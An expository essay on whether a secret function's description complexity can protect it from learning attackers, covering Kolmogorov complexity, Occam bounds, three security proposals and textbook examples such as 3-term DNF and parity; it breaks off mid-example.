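# Does an attacker's inductive bias limit the security of a system protected only by description complexity?

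## Description length, learners and the security claim in question

Some security systems depend on a secret function, a rule for turning inputs into outputs that only its owner should be able to compute. For example, a chip responds to numerical challenges in a way that no other chip should be able to reproduce. A vendor scrambles a program so that customers can run it without learning how it works. A generator produces a sequence of numbers that nobody should be able to continue without knowing its starting state. An attacker can usually collect some input-output pairs, and the owner hopes that these will not be enough to predict the other outputs.

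One argument for that hope is that the function is too complex for anyone to learn, so it is safe. People who make this argument usually rely on one of two facts. Either the shortest description they know of the function is long (some researchers have proposed measuring security by that length), or a learning program trained on examples has failed to learn the function.

Description length depends on the language used. A function that takes a million bits to write as a table may need only a thousand as a formula. A learning program also has its own language, since its design makes some functions easy to express and others nearly impossible. A defender may therefore measure complexity in one language while the attacker works in another. How much this difference matters depends on some mathematics, most of it elementary, and on computing time, about which description length gives little information.

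### Complexity depends on the language

A description language is a fixed way of writing functions or strings down, such as a programming language, a class of formulas or a set of features. The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write the object down in that language. The most general choice is a full programming language. Fix a universal machine U, meaning a machine that can imitate any other. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

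$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The first ten thousand digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use both examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory* and show by counting that nearly all strings are complex in any one language. Fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs are shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in $2^k$ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself.

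The complexity of most strings would help the defender if anyone could certify that a given string was one of the complex ones, but in general nobody can. No algorithm computes K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general it can't establish that the latest one is the shortest. The length of the shortest known description is therefore only an upper bound on complexity, and security would need a lower bound.

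One theorem seems to rescue the idea of an objective measure. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

This is the invariance theorem. The proof puts an interpreter for V's language, written in U's language, in front of the shortest V-program for x. The result is a U-program for x that is longer by c, the length of the interpreter. If U runs LISP and V runs Java, c is the size of a LISP program that runs Java. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) shows that the same proof works for functions in place of strings, which is the version needed when the secret is a function.

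The constant is negligible for very long strings, but it can matter for a practical secret, which is short. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, review later attempts to estimate the constant. John Tromp reduced a universal program to 425 bits in combinatory logic, a very sparse formal language. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens et al. estimate between $10^4$ and $10^5$ bits, using what they acknowledge is a rough analogy with the Pascal interpreters of the 8-bit era, which sometimes fitted into a few kilobytes.

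If a secret has a 1,000-bit description in the attacker's language, and the interpreter for that language takes 20,000 bits in the defender's, the theorem allows the secret's complexity in the defender's language to be as high as 21,000 bits. The defender could correctly measure 15,000 bits and still overstate the attacker's description length by a factor of fifteen. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement that a particular string has a particular complexity "is not very meaningful".

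For every string there is an optimal interpreter under which its complexity is zero, because the string can be built into the machine and printed by the empty program (*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, 2021). Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, concludes, with informal proofs, that no description language is privileged and that the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data. An attacker can't exploit this directly, because building a secret into a language requires already knowing the secret. But an attacker can bring languages that suit whole families of designs, and the practical question is how much work it takes to bring many of them.

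### What a learner adds to its data

An attacker who learns from examples has to generalize beyond them, and the examples alone never determine how. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Muhlstein compares a learner that fits straight lines, y = ax + b, with one that fits parabolas of fixed width, y = x² + ax + b. Given the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first learner fits y = x and predicts 3 at x = 3, while the second fits y = x² and predicts 9. Both fit the data perfectly with two adjustable parameters, so a complexity measure that counts parameters rates them as equally complex. Which one predicts well depends on the process that generated the points.

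A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, starting weights, training procedure and representation (how it encodes inputs and candidate functions), among other things.

A defender may appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which people often cite to argue that every problem needs a learner made for it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish two versions. In David Wolpert's version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs if all possible ways of labelling inputs with 0 or 1 are equally likely. In the other version, for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly while another learner does perfectly.

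Neither version implies that a particular secret is secure. A uniformly random function on 64-bit inputs is a table of $2^{64}$ bits, or more than two million terabytes, which no chip can hold. Any function that fits in a device is therefore a rare exception among the functions Wolpert averages over. Goldblum and colleagues make the same point about ordinary data. Almost all uniformly random data sets are incompressible, and they prove that no classifier of bounded size does appreciably better than guessing on these once the data set is large enough. Real data sets, however, compress well. The second version even counts against the defender, because if every learner fails some task that another learner solves, one learner's failure on a secret is poor evidence that the next will fail.

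The same team found that neural networks have a broad bias towards simplicity. They reshaped tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images and gave them to convolutional networks, which are designed for computer vision. They could still prove bounds that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. They also defined a small language of expressions that generate number sequences and used it to test GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. GPT-3 produced simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and larger versions showed a stronger bias. Networks with random, untrained weights had the bias too.

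So a defender should not assume that the attacker lacks a specially made learner. But the experiments don't show that networks find every short program. Goldblum and his co-authors measured the simplicity of number sequences in languages they had designed themselves. A function can be short in LISP and still look like noise to a network, and cipher designers aim for functions like this.

### How many examples a short description needs

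Learning theory can quantify the advantage of a good language. Its standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. An unknown function f labels inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner sees m of these labeled examples and outputs a hypothesis h. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, h disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution.

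Suppose the learner always outputs the shortest function that fits all its examples. Let its language be prefix-free, so that no description is the beginning of another. The description lengths |h| then obey Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_h 2^{-|h|} \le 1$$

This holds because an endless sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a given description $h$ with probability $2^{-|h|}$. The sequence cannot begin with two different descriptions, so these probabilities sum to at most 1.

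The rest of the derivation follows *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). Take one function h whose error is larger than some threshold $\epsilon_h$. Each random example exposes it with probability above $\epsilon_h$, so it survives m examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon_h)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-m\epsilon_h}$. Now allow long descriptions a larger error than short ones:

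$$\epsilon_h = \frac{|h| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With this choice h survives with probability at most $\delta \, 2^{-|h|}$. Add these probabilities up over every function in the language, and by Kraft's inequality the total is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m examples has an error no larger than its own threshold. The target f fits the examples too, which means that the learner's answer is no longer than L, the description length of f. An error of at most ε follows as soon as

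$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(L \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For a secret of L = 1,000 bits and ε = δ = 0.01, the bracket comes to 693.1 + 4.6, and about 69,800 examples are enough. The description length accounts for nearly all of them. An attacker who wants a failure chance of one in a million instead of one in a hundred needs only about 920 more examples. If the language isn't prefix-free, the conversion in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) turns L bits into $L + 2\log_2 L + 1$, which adds 21 bits here, or some 1,450 examples.

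Theorists call this an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. But the proof's only requirement for the language is that the learner choose it before seeing the data. The language doesn't have to be a natural one, and its short descriptions don't have to look simple to anyone.

An attacker can therefore settle on many. Give language i a weight $p_i$, with weights that sum to at most 1. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the bookkeeping as sharing out a budget: δ is the total risk of being misled by the sample, and each function gets a share of it in proportion to its weight. A function with an $L_i$-bit description in language i gets the weight $p_i 2^{-L_i}$, as if its description were $\log_2(1/p_i)$ bits longer. In the bound, L becomes

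$$\min_i \left( L_i + \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} \right)$$

Hedging evenly over 1,024 languages adds only 10 bits, or about 700 examples. If the defender measures the secret at a million bits, the bound gives about 69 million examples. But if just one of the attacker's 1,024 languages describes the same function in 1,000 bits, about 70,500 examples suffice, and the attacker need not know in advance which language does so.

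The bound also gives only a sufficient number of examples, so a long description doesn't prove that an attacker needs many. For example, a function on 64-bit inputs might output 0 except at a million arbitrary places. A typical list of the exceptions takes about 45 million bits. But always answering 0 is wrong on fewer than one in ten trillion uniformly random inputs, so the function is trivial to predict despite its long description.

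### Data is cheap, search may not be

The discussion so far covers the number of examples a learner needs, but not the computation needed to find a function that fits them. The obvious method is to try all descriptions in order of length, which for a 1,000-bit secret can mean $2^{1000}$ candidates, a number with 302 digits. Servedio stresses that polynomially many examples can be enough even when the target may be any circuit of polynomial size, which covers more or less anything a device computes quickly, but that the general method for exploiting those examples takes exponential time.

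If anything protects a compact secret in heavy use, then, it is the computation needed to find it. The work of a blind search grows exponentially with description length. Ten extra bits require 700 more examples but multiply the search by 1,024, whether the bits come from the secret or from the attacker's hedging. Leonid Levin, whom Bauwens and colleagues quote, made a related complaint about the invariance constant, saying that where complexity appears in an exponent, only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. A real learner does not search blindly, though. With the right representation it may compute a fitting function directly, and knowing that the description is 1,000 bits long then gives almost no indication of how long that takes.

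A proper learner must output a hypothesis of the same form as the target, such as a formula of the same type. An improper learner may output a hypothesis in any form that is quick to evaluate. An attacker who only wants to predict outputs has no reason to be limited to proper learners.

Theorists prove two kinds of hardness result. Representation-dependent results show that learning is hard for learners that must answer in one stated form, while representation-independent results show that it is hard for every efficient learner, whatever form its answer takes. According to Servedio, the first kind generally needs only worst-case assumptions in the style of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast algorithm. The second rests on stronger assumptions, like those cryptographers make, that certain problems are hard on average. Some unproven assumption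 is unavoidable, because if P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a small circuit to fit any data that such a circuit had produced. A claim that a system is too complex for anyone to learn requires a representation-independent result.

### What the attacker sees and what counts as success

A security claim of this kind means little until the defender specifies the attacker. The basic attacker knows the general design but not the secret settings, and sees random examples of inputs with their outputs. A stronger attacker can also make membership queries, which are requests for the function's output on inputs the attacker chooses. Anyone who has the chip or the program can do this repeatedly. Some systems expose more, such as the scrambled code itself, and the defender must account for that too. The attacker has large but limited computing power, and may use any learner, representation or mixture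 of languages that doesn't have the secret built in.

Success normally means approximate recovery in the PAC sense, which is a small error on inputs from the distribution that produced the examples. Servedio explains that learning theory does not require more because a learner might have to see every input to rule out every rare exception. Approximate recovery is often enough for an attacker. For example, suppose a verifier checks a chip with 128 yes-or-no challenges and accepts only a perfect score. A forger who guesses passes with probability $2^{-128}$, while one whose predictor errs independently on 1% of challenges passes with probability 0.28. Exact recovery is the right standard when an almost correct answer is useless, as with a cipher key.

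The PAC guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution on which the attacker trained. A verifier who draws challenges from a different distribution may defeat a predictor that was highly accurate on the original one, at least until the attacker collects examples from the new distribution.

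## Three proposals to measure security by description length

Several security researchers have nonetheless proposed using description length to measure security. This would let a defender measure a system's security without first listing every way to attack it. Stephen Bush and his colleagues applied the idea to computer networks, Rabih Mohsen and Alexandre Miranda Pinto to obfuscated programs, and Dusko Pavlovic to the work of inventing an attack. All three proposals build on Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute, so anyone applying them has to estimate it.

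### Low complexity as a weak point

Bush, Evans and Kilkarnni (2003) reported on a General Electric project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in *Imperishable Networks*. They were dissatisfied with an earlier tool from the same laboratory, which traced likely attack paths through a network but only worked if someone had already listed the vulnerabilities. To catch attacks that nobody had thought of yet, they adopted the working hypothesis that vulnerabilities are places of low complexity.

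They picture the attacker as a scientist who watches a system, forms theories about how it works and tests them. Suppose the attacker has recorded x, a string of l(x) bits, and has a theory m, a program of l(m) bits that outputs x. A series of fair coin tosses spells out x itself with probability $2^{-l(x)}$ and spells out the program with probability $2^{-l(m)}$. The theory is therefore a likelier source of the record than pure chance by a factor of

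$$\frac{2^{-l(m)}}{2^{-l(x)}} = 2^{\,l(x)-l(m)}$$

If a 1,000-bit rule reproduces a 10,000-bit traffic log, the factor is $2^{9000}$, and the attacker can be sure that the fit is not a coincidence. Bush et al. conclude that the shorter a component's description, the sooner attackers will understand it and therefore manipulate it.

This conclusion goes beyond what the formula supports. The factor measures how much an attacker should trust a short theory once they have it, but not how long it takes to find. It also compares a theory with chance rather than with other theories. Rules of 1,000 and 1,010 bits both beat chance overwhelmingly, and the formula favors the shorter by a factor of only about a thousand. Switching to a description language that saves 20 bits on the longer rule reverses their ranking.

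Bush and colleagues saw part of this problem. They define apparent complexity as the length of the shortest description that a particular observer can find, which lies between K(x) and l(x). Encryption, one of their examples, makes a message look far more complex to an outsider while leaving its actual complexity about the same. A defender needs to know the system's apparent complexity to the attacker. To estimate it, Bush and colleagues suggest that the defender look for the shortest description of everything visible from outside the system. They add that the estimate is accurate only if the defender knows at least as much as the attacker. The defender therefore has to know every description language the attacker might use, although the method was supposed to work without advance knowledge of attacks.

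They also answer the common criticism that complex components may be vulnerable because their own designers don't fully understand them. They reply that an attacker must still understand a component well enough to manipulate it. This reply isn't strong, because an attacker usually needs to understand one flaw, not the whole component. A program of a million lines can have a very long description and still fail because one line doesn't check the length of an input.

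### What the compressors measured

In *On The Effectiveness of Kolmogorov Complexity Estimation to Discriminate Semantic Types*, Bush and Hughes estimated complexity mostly with data compressors. The combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound on the complexity of the original. They tried five estimators: zip, bzip, Lempel-Ziv compression, an entropy formula that depends only on the proportion of 1s in the data, and a measure called Psi based on the data's frequency spectrum.

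Each of these amounts to a very limited description language. In a block that repeats 01 for a thousand bits, half the bits are 1s, so the entropy formula gives the highest possible complexity, while zip, which replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, shrinks the block to almost nothing. Over the whole test set of real files, entropy also gave the highest average complexity and zip the lowest.

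Bush and Hughes tested whether complexity estimates can identify data types. They took at least ten samples each of audio, Word documents, executable programs, images, plain text and video, cut them into windows, and had a classifier guess the type from the estimates alone. With zip as the only estimator, some types had such similar estimates that the researchers expected many errors, and they also scored a version that merged the six types into three pairs. They concluded that complexity estimates can identify data types and could, for example, reveal a program hidden inside a document without relying on file headers, which are easy to fake. The experiment included no attacks, so it leaves open whether data with low measured complexity are easier to exploit.

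The earlier project had come closer to real attacks. Its researchers ran scripts that exploit FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, and found that the recorded attack sessions compressed better than normal sessions of similar length. They also built a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with packets. The detector adds up the estimated complexities of the individual packets and subtracts that of all the packets joined together. A large difference means the packets repeat each other. In a test, legitimate audio traffic triggered a false alarm in a simple packet counter but hardly changed the complexity reading. These results are good for repetitive attacks, but an attacker who knows the detector relies on compression can fill the packets with random bytes to evade it.

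Bush and Hughes note that an attacker may describe the same system in different languages, as bits, system calls, object code, source code or scripts, and that all these levels exist at once. They suggest that a map of complexity therefore needs an extra dimension for depth through the layers of encoding. A component can look like noise at one level and follow a simple rule at another, and the attacker can work at whichever level is easiest.

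In *A Kolmogorov Complexity Approach for Measuring Attack Path Complexity*, Idika and Bhargava write an attacker's route through a network as a string of vulnerabilities and take the string's length as the difficulty of the route. This length depends heavily on the notation. One of their seven-step routes, in which five steps exploit the same flaw, has length 7 if every step requires fresh effort, 3 if whatever opened the first machine also opens the others with that flaw, and 4 if the final target needs something different. They accept this flexibility as long as the modeller states the assumptions. But the assumptions concern what the attacker already knows, and they may not hold for a given attacker.

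### Scrambled programs and random padding

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. In 2015 Mohsen and Miranda Pinto, in *Algorithmic Information Theory for Obfuscation Security*, proposed to measure the added difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity. They call a scrambled program P′ c-unintelligible with respect to the original P if

$$K(P') \ge (c+1)\,K(P)$$

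With c = 9, for example, the scrambled program must be at least ten times as complex as the original. The reasoning is that an attacker who can't find regularities in the code can't summarize it, and so can't understand it.

Because c comes from a ratio, it is very sensitive to the description language. Suppose the original program has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the scrambled version 100,000, so that c = 99. In another language, both programs might take 20,000 more bits to describe, which the invariance theorem allows if the interpreter is that long. The ratio is then 120,000 to 21,000, and c falls below 5, though the programs are the same.

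A lemma in the paper also shows where the extra complexity has to come from. The obfuscator computes P′ from P and a secret key λ, so P′ can't be much more complex than P and λ together. It follows that

$$|\lambda| \ge c\,K(P) - O(1)$$

where O(1) stands for a constant that depends on the obfuscator. Practically all the added complexity is therefore random material from the key. An obfuscator that rearranges code by a short fixed rule, without a key, scores almost nothing, however baffling the result is to read.

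Random material is easiest to add where it doesn't affect what the program does, and Mohsen and Miranda Pinto use this to refute their own first definition. Let P′ be the original program with the random key appended. If the program has 1,000 bits of complexity and the key has 99,000, then c is about 99. But the original program is unchanged at the start of the file, so an attacker only has to know where it ends, which takes about 17 bits.

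Their repair uses mutual information, which measures how much a description of one program shortens the description of the other:

$$I(P;P') = K(P') - K(P' \mid P)$$

Here K(P′ | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs P′ when given P. Up to logarithmic terms, I(P;P′) also equals K(P) − K(P | P′). The scrambled program is ε-secure if I(P;P′) ≤ εK(P), meaning it reveals at most a fraction ε of the information in the original. The padded program fails this test, as it should, because it reveals nearly all of that information.

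The new definition does not cover an attacker who needs only the program's behaviour. Mohsen and Miranda Pinto explicitly assume that the attacker knows almost completely what the program does, and they want to hide only how the vendor wrote it. That is a reasonable aim for a company protecting a clever implementation, but it does not help the owner of a secret function. Their positive results also cover only passive attackers, who don't transform the code they obtain.

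A short calculation with the chain rule they use in their proofs shows that behaviour can't be hidden under this definition at all. Let s be a table of the program's outputs, say on its first thousand inputs. Anyone can produce s by running P or by running P′. To describe both programs together, it is therefore enough to describe s once and then add whatever is left of each. The saving is K(s), so apart from logarithmic terms

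$$I(P;P') \ge K(s)$$

A program can then be ε-secure only if its behaviour, as recorded in any such table, accounts for at most about a fraction ε of its description. The rest must consist of things like comments, variable names or a roundabout way of doing the job.

One of the paper's own examples, a password checker whose obfuscator deletes the comments and renames the variables, fits this description. Mohsen and Miranda Pinto point out that ε can be as small as one likes if the original has long enough comments and names. With 9,900 bits of comments and names and 100 bits of program structure, ε is 0.01. They use this to show that an obfuscated program can be secure in their sense without being more complex than the original. But anyone can still read the comparison that decides whether to grant access, and renaming variables does not conceal a password stored in the code.

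### The effort of inventing an attack

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, considers the work the attacker has to do rather than the complexity of the system. Modern cryptographers assume that an attacker has limited computing power. Pavlovic observes that they also assume somebody will find any fast attack that exists, which amounts to assuming the attacker has unlimited skill as a programmer. He asks whether a system could be secure because the attack on it, although quick to run, is very hard to invent.

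He calls the effort of inventing it logical complexity: the amount of computation needed to derive the attack from a description of the system. A naive definition fails immediately. The fastest program that outputs an attack A is "print A", which already contains A and does no deriving. Pavlovic therefore considers only the shortest programs. For a system S and an attack A he defines an algorithmic distance C and a logical distance D:

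$$C(S,A) = \min\{\ell(p) : p(S) = A\}$$

$$D(S,A) = \min\{T(p,S) : p(S) = A,\ \ell(p) = C(S,A)\}$$

Here p is a program that takes the code of S and outputs the code of A, ℓ(p) is its length, and T(p,S) is the number of steps it takes. So C is the length of the shortest derivation of the attack, and D is the running time of the fastest derivation of that length. A system is logically secure if D(S,A) is large for every attack A.

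The invariance theorem limits how much C can change when the description language changes, but it does not limit the change in D. Suppose S includes an encrypted message whose opening words are public, and the attack is to decrypt it with the correct 128-bit key. One program that produces this attack contains the key and finishes immediately. Another tries every key until the opening words appear, which can take $2^{128}$ steps. If the search loop takes 100 bits in one language, the search program is 28 bits shorter than the program containing the key, and D is enormous. If the loop takes 150 bits in another language, the program containing the key is shorter, and D is close to zero.

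Pavlovic acknowledges that his definition ignores slightly longer programs that may run much faster. Charles Bennett's logical depth, the older measure that D simplifies, has an extra parameter to allow for them. In the encryption example, an allowance of 28 bits or more makes D stable across the two languages, but at a value near zero, because the program with the key now always qualifies. The attack then counts as easy to derive, although nobody without the key can carry it out. This is the "Print A" problem in a different form, since D includes the time a derivation takes to run but not the time an attacker needs to find it.

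His most vivid example concerns the question whether P equals NP. Imagine a system whose every successful attack would yield a proof that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and if they are right, no such attack exists. Now imagine another system, L, whose every successful attack would yield a proof that P ≠ NP. An attack on L may well exist and may even run quickly, but whoever finds it will have settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Write d for the effort of turning an attack $A_L$ into the proof. Pavlovic argues, under some further assumptions, that

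$$D(L, A_L) + d \ge D(L, P \ne NP)$$

If d is small, finding the attack is nearly as hard as finding the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, so he suggests that L could safely guard a bank account holding that much, since a thief would leave behind a proof worth more than the stolen money.

This works as a thought experiment, and it separates the difficulty of running an attack from the difficulty of thinking of one. However, Pavlovic does not construct L, and nobody has a lower bound on how hard the proof is to find. Publishing the proof would also end the protection for every user of L at once.

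### Hiding the lock

Pavlovic presents his ideas as a challenge to Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article on military cryptography. Under this principle, a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security people often shorten this to "no security by obscurity". In Pavlovic's analogy, a thief who understands how a lock works should still need the right key. He argues that defenders can improve their odds by obscuring their algorithms and behaviour as well as their keys, while studying the attacker's algorithms and behaviour.

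The standard reply is that a hidden mechanism is a bad kind of secret. According to CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a page from Purdue University's security research centre, a cryptographic mechanism that depends on a secret algorithm is weak. Cryptographers do rely on secrets, as Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* points out, but they choose carefully which ones. An owner can replace a leaked key in seconds, whereas a leaked design compromises every copy of the product. Secrecy also keeps out the people who might have found the flaws first. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, warn that systems become more vulnerable when people can't openly discuss the weaknesses in their algorithms. (This Bush is the network engineer Randy Bush, not Stephen.)

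Pavlovic concedes much of this. He reports that reverse engineering is usually easy enough that nobody should rely on it being hard, and gives DVDs as an example. Each disc had to carry its own decryption key to be playable, so the protection depended on users not knowing where to look. The cipher was also so weak that a computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by brute force in 18 seconds.

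He answers that reconstructing a hidden algorithm is a different task from inventing a new one, and that inventing can be hard even when all the code is public. This is a fair point, but it also means that logical complexity is no longer at issue in the dispute with Kerckhoffs. In the example of L, the attacker may read the whole design, and only the attack remains unknown. Designers of ordinary ciphers also hope that nobody will think of a fast attack. They cannot support that hope by measuring logical complexity, because no one knows how to measure it.

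A note added in 2023 to Pavlovic's project page, ASECOLab's *Security by obscurity*, is more optimistic. According to the note, estimating how hard a given function is to program was "science fiction" in 2011, but large language models, which compress text well, have since made approximating algorithmic complexity a daily practice. A language model still provides only an upper bound on that complexity, in a description language shaped by its training data. And if a defender can estimate the difficulty of an attack by asking a model to write it, the attacker can also ask a model to write it.

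### A compressor and a cipher

AES, the standard cipher for much of the world's encrypted data, provides a simple test for any estimator of this kind. In counter mode, AES encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under a secret key and joins the results. Each result is 16 bytes, so 62,500 of them make a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Zip cannot compress this file and makes it slightly larger by adding a header. But the file has a short description: an AES program, a 128-bit key and the length of the output. If the program takes 4 kilobytes, the description is about 32,000 bits, and zip overstates the complexity by a factor of about 250. For a gigabyte, the factor would be about 250,000, because the description grows by only a few bits.

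If the secret key is replaced with 128 zeros and published, zip still can't compress the file, so its measured complexity is as high as before, but anyone can reproduce every byte. With the original secret key, a defender who holds it can write down the 32,000-bit description, which is shorter than many ordinary documents. The hypothesis that vulnerabilities are places of low complexity would then require the defender to mark this file as a weak point, even though an attacker without the key has no known practical way to predict its next byte.

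## Two textbook functions: three-term formulas and parity

Unlike AES output, some functions become easy to learn once the attacker changes the description language. Learning theorists use two of them as standard examples, both small enough to work through by hand.

### Three terms or many clauses

A literal is an input bit or its negation. A 3-term DNF formula (short for disjunctive normal form) is an OR of three terms, each of which is an AND of literals. For example,

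$$f = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee x_5$$

outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1, or the next two are, or the fifth is. With n input bits, a term can contain each bit as it stands, negated or not at all, so there are $3^n$ terms and at most $3^{3n}$ formulas. For n = 20 that makes $3^{60}$, and about 95 bits are enough to write any one of them down. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound asks for

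$$m \ge \frac{60 \ln 3 + \ln 20}{0.1} = \frac{65.9 + 3.0}{0.1} \approx 690$$

examples. An attacker who has these 690 examples and finds any 3-term formula that fits them all can expect to be right on at least 90% of inputs.

The difficulty is finding such a formula. Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that no efficient algorithm properly learns 3-term DNF under every input distribution unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists believe that RP = NP, which is the counterpart of P = NP for randomized algorithms.

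Their proof turns a graph-colouring problem into a set of examples. The problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Each point i has its own input bit $x_i$. Each point also has a positive example (label 1), with a 0 at that point and 1s everywhere else. Each link has a negative example (label 0), with 0s at the two linked points and 1s everywhere else.

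Take four points with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. The positive examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and the negative ones are 0011, 0101, 1001 and 1100. One valid colouring makes points 1 and 4 red, 2 green and 3 blue. For each colour, write a term containing the bits of all the points that do not have that colour:

$$(x_2 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_4)$$

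Every positive example makes this formula true, because its only 0 is at a bit that the term for that point's colour leaves out. A negative example could make a term true only if the term left out both linked points, and then the two points would have the same colour. The argument also runs backwards. Given any 3-term formula that fits the examples, colour each point by the first term that leaves out its bit, and the result is a valid colouring. (Terms with negated bits need a small repair first.)

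We can run a proper learner on these examples with ε set so low that misclassifying even one exceeds the allowed error. If a colouring exists, the learner will probably produce a formula that fits every example, and if none exists, it can't. A fast proper learner would therefore solve the colouring problem.

Letting the learner use a few extra terms doesn't help it much. Pitt and Valiant show that when the target has k ≥ 4 terms, the problem stays hard even if the learner may answer with 2k − 3 terms, such as five for a target of four. But they note that their proofs establish hardness only for particular distributions, so a defender who picks a formula at random and feeds it random inputs gets no assurance from the theorem, even against proper learners.

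An improper learner avoids the problem by multiplying the formula out. OR distributes over AND just as multiplication distributes over addition, so

$$T_1 \vee T_2 \vee T_3 = \bigwedge_{a \in T_1,\; b \in T_2,\; c \in T_3} (a \vee b \vee c)$$

The right-hand side is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three literals, with one literal taken from each term. The five-bit formula f becomes

$$(x_1 \vee x_3 \vee x_5) \wedge (x_1 \vee x_4 \vee x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3 \vee x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_4 \vee x_5)$$

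Clauses are easy to learn by elimination. The learner starts with every possible clause, deletes each one that is false on some positive example, and outputs the AND of the rest. Five bits give ten literals, so there are $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible clauses if each ordered choice of three literals counts separately. Suppose the first positive example is 11000. It makes $\bar{x}_1$, $\bar{x}_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ false, so the learner deletes the 125 clauses built only from these five literals. The example 00110 removes another 124, and 00001 another 109, which leaves 642. Once every positive input has appeared, 294 remain. Of these, 24 are the target's four clauses in six orders each, and the other 270 are always true because they contain a bit together with its negation.

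The learner never deletes a clause of the target, because every positive example makes all of the target's clauses true. The learner's final formula therefore outputs 0 wherever the target does. It also outputs 1 on every positive example in the data, so it fits all the data and the Occam bound applies.

The bound is much higher than before, because the class of possible answers is much larger. With n = 20 there are $40^3 = 64{,}000$ clauses, and the answer can be any subset of them:

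$$m \ge \frac{64{,}000 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{0.1} \approx 444{,}000$$

The attacker needs over 600 times as many examples, but much less computation. Checking 64,000 clauses against 444,000 examples takes about 28 billion simple steps, which a laptop can do in minutes. Trying all $3^{60}$ formulas at a billion a second would take more than a trillion years.

The bound of 444,000 is higher than necessary because it counts the same clause in several orders. Counting only the 9,920 distinct clauses that aren't always true lowers it to about 69,000. Twenty bits is also unrealistically small, because the attacker could tabulate all 1,048,576 possible inputs. At 100 bits a table is infeasible, but elimination still works. The same formulas then give about 3,300 examples for the DNF form and 55 million for the clause form (again counting ordered choices).

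The 20-bit secret takes 95 bits to write as a three-term formula and can take 64,000 bits to write as clauses, yet the attacker should choose clauses. Kearns and Valiant use the two-term version of this example in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* to illustrate the limits of representation-dependent hardness results.

Pitt and Valiant also prove that properly learning Boolean threshold functions is intractable under the same assumption. A Boolean threshold function outputs 1 if at least some number of chosen features are present, such as five out of a list of twelve. But if the learner may weight the features with any real numbers, each example becomes a linear inequality in the weights, and, as Servedio explains, linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. The learner then outputs a linear threshold function,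 which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

Multiplying out becomes slow as the number of terms grows, because k terms need clauses of k literals, and there are $(2n)^k$ of these, or about $10^{23}$ for ten terms on 100 bits. According to Servedio, nobody has improved on this kind of running time in four decades for a constant number of terms, at least for learners that see only random examples. Learners that can make membership queries are much faster. Their running time grows with $2^k$ times a polynomial in n, and $2^k$ is only 1,024 for ten terms.

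### Parity by elimination

A parity function has a secret n-bit mask a and outputs $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$ modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits selected by the mask are 1.

The mask for a parity of 20 bits is only 20 bits long, but the DNF formula needs 524,288 terms. Every term has to mention all 20 bits, because flipping an omitted bit would change the parity while leaving the term true. Each term therefore covers exactly one input, and half of the $2^{20}$ inputs have odd parity. A CNF formula needs just as many clauses. Weighted sums don't help either. Servedio cites a result of Minsky and Papert that a polynomial in the inputs whose sign gives the parity of n bits must have degree n.

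The mask is also easy to compute. Suppose that an attacker has four examples of a four-bit parity: 1100→1, 0110→1, 0011→0 and 0001→1. Each example is a linear equation in the bits of the mask:

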